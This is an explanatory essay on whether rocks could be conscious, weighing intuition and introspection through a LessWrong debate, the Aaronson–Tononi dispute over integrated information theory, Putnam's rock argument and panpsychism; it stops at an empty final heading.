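# Are Rocks Conscious? How Far to Trust Our Intuitions About Other Things and Introspection About Ourselves

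## The two intuitions and the terms needed to compare them

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, such as seeing a colour or feeling an ache. Most people assume that other humans have it, and that dogs and bats do too, but they are unsure about snails and don't attribute it to rocks. Nobody has a test for experience that works across all these cases, so judgements about things very unlike humans rely heavily on intuition, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust it. Part of the disagreement concerns a second intuition, that introspection gives people only a rough picture of their own experience. If people can't accurately describe their own experience, their failure to imagine any in a rock may be weak evidence that it has none.

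### The 2022 exchange

People argued over the two intuitions in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum for philosophy, rationality and AI. The thread was a response to *Consciousness Actually Explained*, which an anonymous author posted on 24 August 2022. The post linked to a long essay that offered a solution to the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with any experience at all. The essay identifies consciousness with existence. On this view, a human brain runs a program, and the program's existence is the person's consciousness. Rocks, atoms and galaxies also exist, so they are conscious too. The author mostly stayed out of the discussion. A commenter called Signer defended this view, and Richard_Kennaway became its main opponent.

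Kennaway began with his experience of his own presence, which he said goes away only in dreamless sleep. He inferred that other people have the same experience because they look like the same sort of thing as him and talk about their inner lives in similar ways. He thought the behaviour of large animals suggests something simpler of the same kind. He said he neither knew nor cared about earthworms, and his answer for rocks was "definitely not." He wrote that a theory of consciousness must explain these observations.

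Signer objected that the item about rocks isn't an observation, because a person observes that he has experience but only infers that rocks have none. Signer then asked whether Kennaway would at least agree that "consciousness is existence" solves the hard problem consistently if one drops the requirement that rocks be unconscious. Kennaway refused to drop it, calling it "a hard requirement."

Kennaway later asked whether a rock has hopes and fears, whether it undergoes erosion as a person might undergo dementia, and whether it feels pain when freezing water splits it. He was confident that the answer to each question is no. Signer agreed, but denied that anything follows about whether the rock has some other kind of experience. Signer then connected the two intuitions. If Kennaway's intuition rests on being unable to imagine what it is like to be a rock, Signer wrote, then his imagining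 what it is like to be himself is "not the most precise model of your consciousness either," since he couldn't give the exact time at which his experience changed from red to blue.

Kennaway never answered that remark directly. He replied that intuitions about what is conscious are a starting point for an investigation, not its conclusion. Their forum argument ended without agreement, and part of the trouble was that they used the same words for different things.

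### Experience, bare and familiar

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the definition that dominates the field. He wrote that a creature is conscious if and only if "there is something that it is like" to be it. He added in a footnote that the word "like" can mislead by suggesting a comparison. The phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what an experience resembles.

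Kennaway accused Signer of something close to this misreading. Signer had written that we discover what it is like to be a rock by doing geology. Kennaway answered that geologists study what rocks are like, not whether there is anything it is like to be one. Signer replied that if consciousness is existence, the two questions have the same answer. That may be so, but the identity then has to be a conclusion of the theory. If Signer made it true by definition, "rocks are conscious" would mean only "rocks exist", which Kennaway never doubted.

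Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines phenomenal consciousness by example, much as one might teach somebody the word "pink". The positive examples include the colours that appear when you press on your closed eyes, a tune imagined in the head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45 while you are thinking about something else. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that all the positive examples have and all the negative ones lack. Rocks are on neither list, and the definition leaves open whether they have experience, as Schwitzgebel deliberately does for snails. He also allows that some version of panpsychism may be true and the negative examples not really negative. He suggests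 that the concept might survive even that, as the feature people falsely assumed those examples to lack.

A thing could in principle have experience without feeling pain, hoping or seeing. This report uses *bare experience* to mean experience of any kind, without implying thought, feeling, perception or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* entry similarly interprets the standard definition of consciousness to mean that a thing is conscious if it has some kind of experience, "no matter how basic". The entry distinguishes experience from thought and calls the idea that electrons have hopes and dreams a caricature of panpsychism.

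The distinction matters for Kennaway's questions about erosion and frost. Anything that feels pain has experience, so "rocks have no experience" entails "rocks feel no pain", but not the reverse. A consistent person can therefore be at most as confident of the first statement as of the second. Someone who is 99.9% sure that rocks feel no pain could consistently have any confidence from 0 to 99.9% that they have no experience. Kennaway's confident "no" answers are probably all correct, but they don't settle whether rocks have any experience at all.

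Without pain, hope and perception, there may seem to be nothing left of "experience". The entry's author thinks the idea of an electron with some extremely basic experience seems coherent, provided the notion of having experience is flexible enough, and treats its plausibility as a separate question that depends on the arguments. It is fair to separate the two questions, but the claim of coherence depends heavily on that condition. Signer never described a rock's experience, except to suggest dreamless sleep as a rough way to picture its lack of thoughts.

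### What panpsychists say about rocks

Panpsychism is compatible with the rock intuition, the judgement that rocks have no experience. Panpsychists hold that experience is fundamental and found throughout the natural world. If the fundamental things are very small, as is usually assumed, their view implies that some particles have experience and that every rock contains such particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on panpsychism notes that a panpsychist can still consistently deny that the rock itself has experience. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead suggested how this could be so. He thought that elementary mental functions coordinate in living bodies, while in lifeless matter they thwart one another and average out to a negligible total.

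Signer makes a stronger claim. When another commenter, Mitchell_Porter, asked whether two thirds of a rock has experience, and whether every subset of its atoms has its own, Signer said yes, and described these experiences as different parts of the consciousness of the universe. Elsewhere, Signer called the theory equivalent to a form of cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is the fundamental conscious thing.

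So a panpsychist can share Kennaway's intuition about rocks. Evidence that rocks have no experience would count against Signer, but it would count against many panpsychists only if it also counted against experience in particles. Ordinary people probably have no settled intuition about particles, since hardly anyone thinks about being one.

### Intuition, introspection and self-models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* (2012) opens with the example claim that a fully rational person does not believe both a statement and its negation. This seems true to most readers as soon as they consider it, before hearing any argument. The claim that rocks have no experience seems true just as immediately.

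Pust (2017), in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to*, reports that some philosophers take intuitions to be beliefs, while others take them to be distinctive conscious states in which something seems to be so. On the second account, an intuition can outlast the belief, much as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. Signer could find it obvious that rocks have no experience and still believe that they do. A theorist who rejects the intuition needn't stop feeling it, but does need to explain why it arises.

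Introspection is a way of forming judgements about one's own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process must meet at least three conditions to count as introspection. It must produce judgements about mental states rather than the outside world, the states must be one's own, and they must be current or only just past. Remembering what one was thinking about yesterday therefore doesn't qualify.

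The condition about ownership means that nobody can introspect a rock. When a person "finds no experience" in a rock, the judgement comes from some other process, perhaps imagination, the everyday habit of reading minds from faces and movements, or inference. Signer's remark was about imagining what it is like to be oneself. This is close to introspection but not quite the same, because one can imagine oneself in states one isn't in.

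A self-model is the information a system holds about its own states and uses to report on and control them. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes "metacognition." Sackur's *Introspection* (2026) treats introspection as the explicit part of that monitoring, the part a subject can express. A self-model is broader than introspection, since it may also contain much that the system uses but can't express.

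Commenters under *Consciousness Actually Explained* disagreed about what a self-model does. Signer thought that a person's model of his own consciousness describes, more or less precisely, something that would be there anyway. On this view, a poor or missing self-model doesn't show whether experience is present. A commenter called Ape in the coat thought that experience comes from the model: people feel what their inner model encodes, and without a model there would be no inner experience. If so, a rock has no experience because it has no model of itself, and the imprecision of human self-models gives no reason to think otherwise.

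### When an intuition counts as evidence

Pust reports that critics call intuitions unverifiable or unreliable, and that defenders think them a justified foundation for philosophical inquiry even though they differ from perception. A piece of elementary probability makes the question more tractable. For a claim $H$ and an observation $E$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)},$$

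that is, how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards. When the ratio is 1, the odds stay where they were and the observation is no evidence either way.

Suppose a house has a fire on 1 evening in 100, and its faulty smoke alarm sounds on 30% of evenings, whether or not there is a fire. Over 10,000 evenings there are 100 fires, and the alarm sounds during 30 of them. It also sounds on 2,970 of the 9,900 evenings without a fire. Of the 3,000 evenings with an alarm, 30 have a fire, which is 1 in 100, the same rate one would have assumed without the alarm. The ratio of the alarm's probability when there is a fire to its probability when there isn't is 0.3/0.3, or 1.

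A new alarm might sound in 95% of fires and on 1% of other evenings, when somebody burns toast. The ratio of these rates is 95, and hearing the alarm raises the chance of a fire from 1% to about 49%. Out of 10,000 evenings, the new alarm stays silent on 5 with a fire and 9,801 without, so its silence cuts the chance of a fire from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, while silence from the faulty alarm leaves the chance unchanged.

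The rock intuition resembles the silence, in that people look at a rock and sense no mind in it. Let $H$ be the claim that rocks have no experience and $E$ the fact that people find this obvious. The top of the ratio, the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true, is presumably high. The dispute is over the bottom, the probability that people would find $H$ just as obvious if rocks did have bare experience. Someone who thinks that such rocks would look and behave exactly as rocks do now will say the two probabilities are equal, which makes the ratio 1. To get a higher ratio, a defender of the intuition has to explain how people's sense of what has a mind would have responded to the rocks' experience.

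A ratio of 1 would return a person to the odds he had on other grounds, and those could still be very low odds that rocks are conscious.

### How the two intuitions differ

A person with the rock intuition denies consciousness to a whole class of objects, all outside himself. The intuition that introspection is rough concerns a person's access to his own consciousness. Neither Signer nor Kennaway doubts that this consciousness exists. Nagel holds that people know what it is like to be human and that this experience is highly specific, but that they lack the vocabulary to describe it adequately and can be wrong about it.

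Schwitzgebel illustrates this roughness by asking whether you constantly feel your feet in your shoes or only when you attend to them. Some researchers think that experience extends well beyond attention and others that it stops there, and Schwitzgebel thinks that people who find the answer obvious from their own case are often overconfident. This doubt goes further than the familiar point that introspection can't reach everything mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection notes that no major philosopher today thinks it can, and the early stages of vision are a standard example of what it misses. But those stages are usually taken to involve no experience, whereas a constant feeling of your feet in your shoes, if it exists, would be an experience.

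The two intuitions also differ in how we could check them. Psychologists can compare what people report about their mental processes with measurements of their behaviour and brains. Sackur writes that when the two conflict, the consensus in cognitive science is to trust the measurements. We can't make this comparison for rocks because they don't report anything, and even for simple organisms, Nagel found it very hard to say in general what would be evidence of experience.

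Signer's remark connects the two intuitions on the condition that the one about rocks comes from being unable to imagine what it is like to be a rock. Replying to another commenter, Signer guessed at a different source, that simple things don't talk. Kennaway's stated reasons seem different from both. He wrote that everything to which he attributes consciousness has a brain, and that damage to different parts of the brain impairs consciousness in different ways. He is inferring from cases he takes as known, which a person could do without trying to imagine being a rock. A rough picture of oneself weakens a judgement about rocks to the extent that the judgement depends on that picture, and on Kennaway's account it may not depend on it much.

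## The view that any theory of consciousness must leave rocks out

Kennaway called it a hard requirement that a theory of consciousness count rocks as unconscious, but he didn't explain why an intuition should be enough to reject a theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered an explanation in 2014, during a public dispute with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose theory implies that some very simple circuits are conscious.

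### Clear cases as the only test

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, Aaronson set aside the hard problem for a more modest one, which he called the "Pretty-Hard Problem": finding a rule that takes a description of a physical system and determines whether the system is conscious. No instrument detects consciousness, so according to Aaronson we can only test the rule on cases where we were already sure of the answer. Most humans are conscious, and so are dogs and horses, though less so. Rocks, livers and existing digital computers aren't conscious, or hardly are. It's unclear what a rule could get right if it gets these cases wrong, but one that gives these answers can be tried on octopuses, fetuses and brain-damaged patients.

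Aaronson asked a commenter to imagine a theory on which a bag of Cheetos is conscious and humans are not. Nobody would use that theory to decide whether frogs are conscious, just as nobody would take advice on a hard moral dilemma from a theory that recommends murder for thrills. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) put the point a little less strictly, allowing logic and simplicity to count alongside the clear cases.

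Conscious Entities (2016), a philosophy blog, reports the physicist Luboš Motl's objection that a theory is supposed to correct our intuitions, so it is pointless if those intuitions decide whether we accept it. But a theory can be tested against intuition in some cases and correct it in others. Aaronson pointed out that physicists checked quantum mechanics against classical physics in situations where classical physics already worked. Physicists had measurements from those situations, however, and nobody has ever measured the absence of experience in a rock. The comparison therefore supports checking theories against known cases, but it doesn't show that the rock is one of them.

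Aaronson also thinks that a theory of consciousness which gets the clear cases wrong is no longer about consciousness. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he compares consciousness with continuity in mathematics. Long before anyone had a formal definition of continuity, people understood roughly that the curve $x^2$ is continuous and that a function which jumps at every whole number is not. They used these examples to choose the definition. The definition could then give a surprising answer for a strange function such as $x\sin(1/x)$, but a definition that made $x^2$ discontinuous would have been a bad one. Likewise, a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice is broken, however elegant the theory behind it. Aaronson counts "a rock is not conscious" and "you are conscious" among the examples that fix what we mean by consciousness. He treats fish, fetuses and coma patients as unclear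 cases, like the strange function.

### Why an intuition might outweigh an argument

Aaronson's case depends on treating the rock intuition as evidence before anyone has shown that it is reliable. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a principle that would permit this, which he calls "phenomenal conservatism". It holds that if something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it, as long as there is no defeater. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, or that it would seem true even if it were false. Huemer applies the principle to perception, memory and intellectual intuition. He argues that rejecting it is self-defeating, because people who reject it do so on the basis of how things seem to them.

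Rocks seem to have no experience. On Huemer's principle, a person may believe that they have none without first proving that his sense of what has a mind is accurate, though other philosophers think he should have to calibrate that sense first. But the "at least some justification" that the principle grants may be very little. The philosopher Peter Markie imagined an expert and a novice panning for gold who both look at a nugget. It seems to be gold to the expert because of her training, and to the novice because he badly wants it to be. Many people find it hard to believe that the two are equally justified, which suggests that justification depends partly on why something seems true.

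Phenomenal conservatism, the principle that we are justified in believing what seems true unless we have reason to doubt it, also doesn't change the likelihood ratio. If a person learns that rocks would seem mindless to him whether or not they had experience, he has a defeater, a reason to stop relying on that intuition. The principle determines who has to argue first, but we still have to ask how the intuition arises to find out whether it survives.

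A stronger defence comes from G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in an argument that he might not have them. Suppose a valid argument with three premises concludes that rocks are conscious, and someone is 90% confident in each premise. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 30%, so he should be at least 70% confident in the conclusion. If he is only 1% confident in it, his opinions are inconsistent. Probability theory doesn't determine which of them he should revise, and a follower of Moore would lower his confidence in the premises.

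Aaronson made a Moorean argument of this kind against Tononi. He wrote that he was far less confident of any of Tononi's postulates than that he and his reader are conscious while his toaster isn't. But this joins two claims of very different strength. A person can be about as certain of being conscious as of anything, yet only fairly sure that the toaster isn't. Moore could also see his hands, whereas nobody can observe a rock's lack of experience. Defenders of the intuition sometimes add that giving it up would undermine everyday mindreading, which would be a further reason to keep it. Without some such addition, the Moorean argument works only for people who are already extremely confident that rocks aren't conscious, and it gives others no reason to become so.

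### What Φ measures

Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience and works towards physics. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, has structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits. They then ask what a physical system would need to match these features. A person sees a whole room, not two separate half-rooms, so the system behind that experience must also resist division into independent halves. The quantity Φ (phi) measures how strongly it resists. The theory equates a system's amount of consciousness with its Φ.

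The official definition is long and has changed several times, so Aaronson worked with a simplified version. Take a system of $n$ parts, each of which updates its state according to the states of others. Divide the parts into two groups, A and B. Hold B's present states fixed, set A's at random, and measure in bits how unpredictable B's next state becomes. This is the effective information from A to B, written $EI(A \to B)$. Do the same in the other direction and add the results:

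$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A).$$

One then searches all the ways of splitting the system in two for the split where the groups depend on each other least. The sum for that split is Φ. During the search, one divides each sum by the size of the smaller group, since otherwise the weakest split would nearly always be one that separates a single part from the rest. Two people who aren't interacting have a joint Φ of zero, because if each group contains one brain, the groups don't depend on each other.

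### How a grid of logic gates can outscore a brain

An XOR gate outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose we arrange 100 of these gates in a 10 by 10 square and connect each to its immediate neighbours. The weakest division runs straight down the middle. Only the 10 gates just right of the line have a neighbour in the left half, so when we randomise that half, each of those 10 gates becomes equally likely to output 0 or 1. That gives 10 bits. Randomising the right half gives another 10, so Φ is 20.

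A square of $n$ gates has $\sqrt{n}$ gates along the middle line, so on this simplified definition its Φ is $2\sqrt{n}$. For a million gates, that is 2,000. A single line of gates has a Φ of 2 whether it contains ten gates or a million, because a cut across it separates just one pair of neighbours. Aaronson gives the same pattern without the constants, with Φ growing as $\sqrt{n}$ for the square and staying fixed for the line.

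Since $\sqrt{n}$ has no upper limit, a large enough square will exceed the Φ of any brain. Nobody knows how large it would have to be, because we lack the brain's full wiring diagram and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a brain's Φ were, for example, a trillion bits, the square would need about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ gates. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, calls the grid "impractically large" and adds that it could have a high Φ while nothing in it changes. If every gate outputs 0, every gate receives only zeros and keeps outputting 0. Φ is still high because it depends on what the gates would do if their inputs were different.

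Aaronson's original example needs far fewer parts. It is a calculation that takes $n$ numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and returns the polynomial's values at $n$ points. Every output depends on every input, which is why engineers use such calculations to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. Aaronson first found that all the possible divisions tied for weakest, which left Φ undefined. He got a definite answer by making half of the outputs duplicate the other half. This reduced the integration but let him prove that Φ equals half of the system's total information content. He took this as a sign that the measure behaves badly. He wrote that with $n$ at around $10^{14}$, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

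One could object that a mathematical function isn't a physical network, and that real gates connect to only a few others. Aaronson answered that engineers can give each gate only about three wires and still make every large group of outputs depend on many inputs. He was certain that such networks aren't conscious. *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* (2021) similarly argues that Φ measures how effectively a network transfers information across its whole extent, and that Tononi has mistaken this for consciousness.

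### What the theory implies about rocks

Integrated information theory agrees, or nearly agrees, with the intuition that rocks aren't conscious. Tononi and Koch suppose for the sake of argument that a grain of sand has hardly any states that make a difference to itself. On that assumption, its Φ is zero and piling up grains doesn't raise it, so there is nothing it is like to be a sand dune. But they grant a minimal experience to a photodiode, a simple light sensor, when it is joined to a memory element. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, think that apples, tables and planets probably aren't conscious either. On their account, such things exist for observers but not for themselves.

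The theory may not exclude rocks as firmly as these examples suggest. In a comment on Aaronson's reply to Tononi, someone called Patrick proposed that a block of diamond might qualify as conscious, since each carbon atom passes vibrations to its neighbours in a regular lattice, much like a grid of gates. He worried that the vibrations would fade before crossing a large diamond, but noted that signals in a physical grid would also fade unless something kept restoring them. Tononi and Koch do not address this question when they make their assumption about the grain of sand.

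So the conflict with common sense is mostly about grids and error-correcting circuits, which few people had any opinion about before 2014. It is also more about how conscious these systems are than whether they are conscious at all. Aaronson wrote that it would be fine for a theory to make such circuits slightly conscious. He objected to a theory on which a square grid is vastly more conscious than a human brain while a line of the same gates has almost no consciousness. He compared this to a theory of temperature on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder. He repeated in *Integrated Information Theory* that he had never objected to panpsychism as such. His complaint has force, and a panpsychist who thinks rocks have some faint experience could make it too.

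The philosopher Adam Pautz raised a different worry, which Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* after a workshop on the theory. Pautz was willing to accept strange predictions from a theory that fitted the data and was more elegant than its rivals. But he didn't understand what it would mean for a grid to have ten times as much consciousness as a wide-awake person. It can't mean ten times as many experiences, or experiences ten times as loud. If Pautz is right, our intuition that the ranking is false may arise partly because the claim has no clear meaning.

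### Why Tononi accepts the conscious grid

Tononi answered Aaronson with a 14-page essay, *Why Scott Should Stare at a Blank Wall and Reconsider*. He agreed that his theory makes a large network of XOR gates conscious, and pointed out that even a plain square grid would be conscious. He didn't regard this as a problem. People once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth, and he thought a theory of consciousness should be judged against established facts before common sense.

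The facts he had in mind come from human brains. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. Yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should have a low Φ. Tononi and Koch also describe experiments in which researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded the electrical response. The response was complex and widespread in conscious people, but local or uniform in people in deep sleep or under general anaesthesia. They propose to confirm the theory in cases like these before extending it to photodiodes and machines, much as physicists inferred black holes from a theory that had worked elsewhere.

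Aaronson replied that Tononi was applying two standards. He said Tononi assumed that the cerebellum isn't conscious, when it could have a rich experience that the rest of the brain never reports. If Tononi dismisses that possibility as implausible, he is relying on the sort of judgement that he told Aaronson not to use about the grid. A commenter called Matt defended Tononi, arguing that the evidence shows the cerebellum contributes nothing to the consciousness that people can report, and that a theory ought to explain this whether or not the cerebellum has a separate consciousness. Aaronson answered that the cerebellum could then support the theory only if we may infer that something isn't conscious because it contributes nothing to our consciousness, and that the same sort of inference counts against the grid being conscious.

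Matt seems right that a theory deserves credit for predicting which parts of the brain matter to a person's reports. But suppose that, on a rival theory, consciousness requires both a high Φ and intelligent behaviour. The rival would make the same predictions as Tononi's theory about awake, sleeping and brain-damaged humans, but it would imply that the grid is unconscious. No human experiment of this kind would favour Tononi's version over the rival. He would have to appeal to something else, such as simplicity, and his critics would appeal to the intuition about the grid.

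Tononi also tried to make a conscious grid more plausible. When we look at a blank wall, he wrote, we are immediately aware of countless locations and how they lie relative to one another, and a physical structure with matching relations must underlie that experience. A grid has such a structure. Aaronson asked why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a rope, whose points also have an order we can see at once, when Tononi's theory implies that a line of gates isn't conscious. Tononi's reason is that the line isn't integrated enough. But as a square grid grows, its ratio of integrated to total information also falls towards zero, which raises the question of why the square is integrated enough.

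David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem, commented under Aaronson's first post that a theory of consciousness could aim either to match our intuitions about which systems are conscious or to be correct about which ones are. He thought the second aim more important, and took Tononi to be pursuing it. A conflict with our intuitions counts against a theory's correctness only to the extent that the intuitions are a guide to the facts. Chalmers suggested that introspective evidence and the simplicity of the underlying principles might also be guides, in which case they could outweigh an intuition about a particular system. Aaronson's claim that the clear cases are "basically the only test" is therefore too strong, though it isn't obvious that the other guides are better.

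### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used ordinary objects to attack a different theory, that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. Many philosophers held this theory, as Putnam himself once had. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. A simple one has two states, A and B, and alternates between them.

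Over four minutes, a rock's temperature drifts and the outside forces on it vary, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. We can label its states in the four minutes $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$, and match them to the machine as follows.

| Minute | State of the rock | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r_1$ | A |
| 2 | $r_2$ | B |
| 3 | $r_3$ | A |
| 4 | $r_4$ | B |

We can now define A as "being in $r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "being in $r_2$ or $r_4$". The laws of physics take the rock from $r_1$ to $r_2$, and so from A to B, and then from B back to A. By this standard the rock has run the program. For a program with a thousand steps, we divide the time into a thousand intervals and make a longer table. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, the rock would have every person's mind.

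Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the machine's table requires the system to go to B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never occurred. If someone had breathed on the rock in the first minute, the rock would have entered a state that isn't in Putnam's list, and his matching doesn't determine what should follow. Putnam has only described one run of the machine after the fact, which doesn't show that the rock implements it.

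Chalmers saw that this reply wasn't enough by itself. Suppose a rock contains something that works as a reliable clock, such as decaying atoms, and something that works as a dial, which can rest in any of many positions. Then one can satisfy the "would" conditions for any automaton that takes no input by defining its states as combinations of clock readings and dial positions. So Chalmers added a requirement based on the structure of the programs relevant to minds, whose states have many components, like the bits in a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the table requires in every possible combination. A hundred two-valued components have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. A rock has plenty of parts, but there is no reason to expect them to influence one another in such a specific pattern.

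Chalmers's conditions wouldn't rule out consciousness in Tononi's grid. Even when every gate outputs 0, the gates are separate parts, and each would respond in a definite way if its neighbours changed. The inactive grid therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for running a simple program of its own, but this doesn't settle whether it has any experience.

Putnam's example also assumes much less than the intuition that rocks aren't conscious. Even Signer, who credits rocks only with bare experience, could reject the conclusion that a rock has a human mind. A theory on which every object has every mind couldn't explain why one person is thinking about lunch and another about rain, so theorists would have good reason to repair it even if rocks had bare experience.

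### Whether the meaning of "conscious" excludes rocks

Aaronson's charge of changing the subject suggests a shorter argument. If unconscious rocks are among the examples that give the word "conscious" its meaning, then anyone who calls rocks conscious is misusing the word, and we needn't investigate further. Aaronson came close to this argument in a note he added to his first post. He took it as an axiom that consciousness is something humans have more of than DVD players, and said that if anyone rejected the axiom, he would simply define a new word for what he was interested in.

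But we can define "consciousness" from our own case. Schwitzgebel's definition by example does this without mentioning rocks. Tononi and Koch also start from one's own experience and treat everything else as inferred. Once the word refers to a feature of our own lives, what else has that feature is a factual question, and the answer could surprise us. People could once have taught a child the word "sun" by pointing at the Sun and saying that the stars were a different kind of thing. They would have used the word correctly but been wrong about the stars.

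Adam McKenty, commenting on Aaronson's second post, showed why the comparison with temperature fails. We can compare many independent examples of heat, because we feel it in water, stoves, sand and skin, but each of us feels consciousness only in himself. McKenty imagined people who could feel heat in just one object, an electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot only when somebody plugs it in and switches it on. They would correctly infer that a dishwasher can get hot, but they would also infer that a frying pan can't, because it has no plug. Their intuitions would work well for kettles and similar machines but would be badly wrong about heat in general.

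Aaronson agreed with the point, but said that the proper counterpart of heat is the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. With this reply, he gives up most of the argument from meaning. Panpsychists agree that rocks lack intelligence. If "conscious" means "showing the observable signs", rocks are unconscious by definition, but we can still ask the original question of whether there is anything it is like to be a thing that shows none of those signs.

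Aaronson is still partly right. The people with the kettle could learn that frying pans get hot, but a theory that made the kettle coldest when it boiled would no longer describe what they called heat. A theory of consciousness that denied experience to awake humans would fail as the faulty thermometer did. Adding a little experience to rocks would be a more tolerable change, closer to physicists' conclusion that even ice contains some heat.

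### The "pseudoscience" letter

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling Tononi's integrated information theory pseudoscience, after wide press coverage of an experiment that tested it against a rival. They mentioned several unwelcome implications of the theory: an inactive grid of logic gates might be conscious, perhaps more so than a human, and so might clusters of brain cells grown in a dish, very early fetuses and, on some interpretations, plants. They raised these examples mainly to show what was at stake for medicine and ethics if the public came to see the theory as established. They justified the label by the lack of any empirical test of the theory as a whole, though they cited its "panpsychist commitments" in the same sentence.

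*Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller exchange in 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, a large group of critics argued that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. This was their main stated objection, and they used the theory's strange implications to support it. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or Pseudo-Consciousness?*, where they described the dispute as one between their approach, which starts with experience, and the more common one, which starts with the functions that brains perform.

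The two complaints are hard to combine. Aaronson praised the theory for being definite enough to be wrong, and he regarded the grid as its refutation. If he is right, the theory made a testable claim that failed. But if the claim about the grid is untestable, the grid can't refute the theory, and common sense about the grid isn't a test result. In 2014 Aaronson told a commenter that either "DVD players are more conscious than humans" was a failed prediction, or the commenter should say what the theory did predict and consider rejecting it as unfalsifiable. A critic who counts the grid as a failed prediction needs the intuition about it to have a likelihood ratio above 1.

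## The view that the intuition misses unfamiliar forms of experience

Many panpsychists accept that their view sounds absurd but think this hardly matters. The philosopher Philip Goff, in *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017), writes that common sense should have "little sway" against a theory that is useful for explaining things. He gives three examples of truths that contradicted common sense: that the Earth is round, that humans share an ancestor with apes, and that time slows down the faster you move.

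In those cases, though, scientists had observations that conflicted with common sense. Goff's case for panpsychism is more abstract. He argues that physics describes what an electron does, but not what it is in itself. We know something about the inner nature of only one piece of matter, the brain, and that nature involves consciousness. He thinks the simplest hypothesis is that other matter is similar. He compares this reasoning to the case for special relativity, which was the most elegant account of the measured speed of light.

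Simplicity alone isn't enough reason to accept a theory. Pruss (2024), in *Panomnipsychism*, describes an even simpler theory, on which every chunk of matter has every possible conscious state at every moment. It needs no complicated laws to match experiences to physical states. The matter that makes up Pruss would have the experience of writing a blog post and, separately, the experience of hang gliding, and the first would include no awareness of the second. No observation could refute this, since nobody observes an absence of consciousness. Pruss doesn't believe the theory, and points out that it conflicts with our intuitions about rocks and trees and would lead quickly to scepticism about the external world. Goff would presumably reject it too, but he would need a reason other than simplicity.

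### Why every theory of mind offends common sense

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, gives a more general reason to discount common sense, arguing that every well-developed theory of the mind violates it somewhere. Materialists, who think everything is physical, usually attribute consciousness to things that process information and respond intelligently to their surroundings. They count rabbits as conscious and would count oddly built aliens too. But the people of the United States also exchange huge amounts of information and act together against threats, so it's hard to see why the country as a whole shouldn't be conscious. Materialists can add a rule to exclude it, but Schwitzgebel thinks such rules always have bizarre consequences of their own.

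Dualists believe in immaterial souls and have to decide which animals have them. Descartes held that animals have no more sensory experience than a clever machine. Dualists who grant souls to more animals risk ending up close to panpsychism. Idealists deny that there is a material world. Schwitzgebel argues that such theories conflict with common sense because common sense is inconsistent about the mind, so no consistent theory could respect all of it.

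Schwitzgebel calls a claim "bizarre" if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, and "crazy" if the evidence also doesn't compel us to believe it. "Crazyism" about the mind is the view that at least one core truth about it must be crazy. One of the bizarre theories has to be true, but experts disagree about which, and we have no "conscious-ometer" to settle even whether a frog has experience. He doesn't expect simplicity to decide the matter either, since idealism is arguably simpler than materialism, and the theory that only you exist is simpler still.

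If Schwitzgebel is right, Aaronson can't reject a theory merely because it contradicts common sense, since all its rivals do too. But it doesn't follow that we're wrong to believe rocks have no experience. Suppose this is one of 20 commonsense beliefs about the mind that can't all be true. At least one is false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, an average of at least 5% each. Someone with no reason to suspect any of them more than the others could still be up to 95% confident that rocks have no experience. Schwitzgebel keeps common sense as a starting point because we have no clearly better tool. He gives almost no credence to the theory that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday. To discount the rock intuition further, a critic has to find something wrong with it specifically.

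### The debunking argument in numbers

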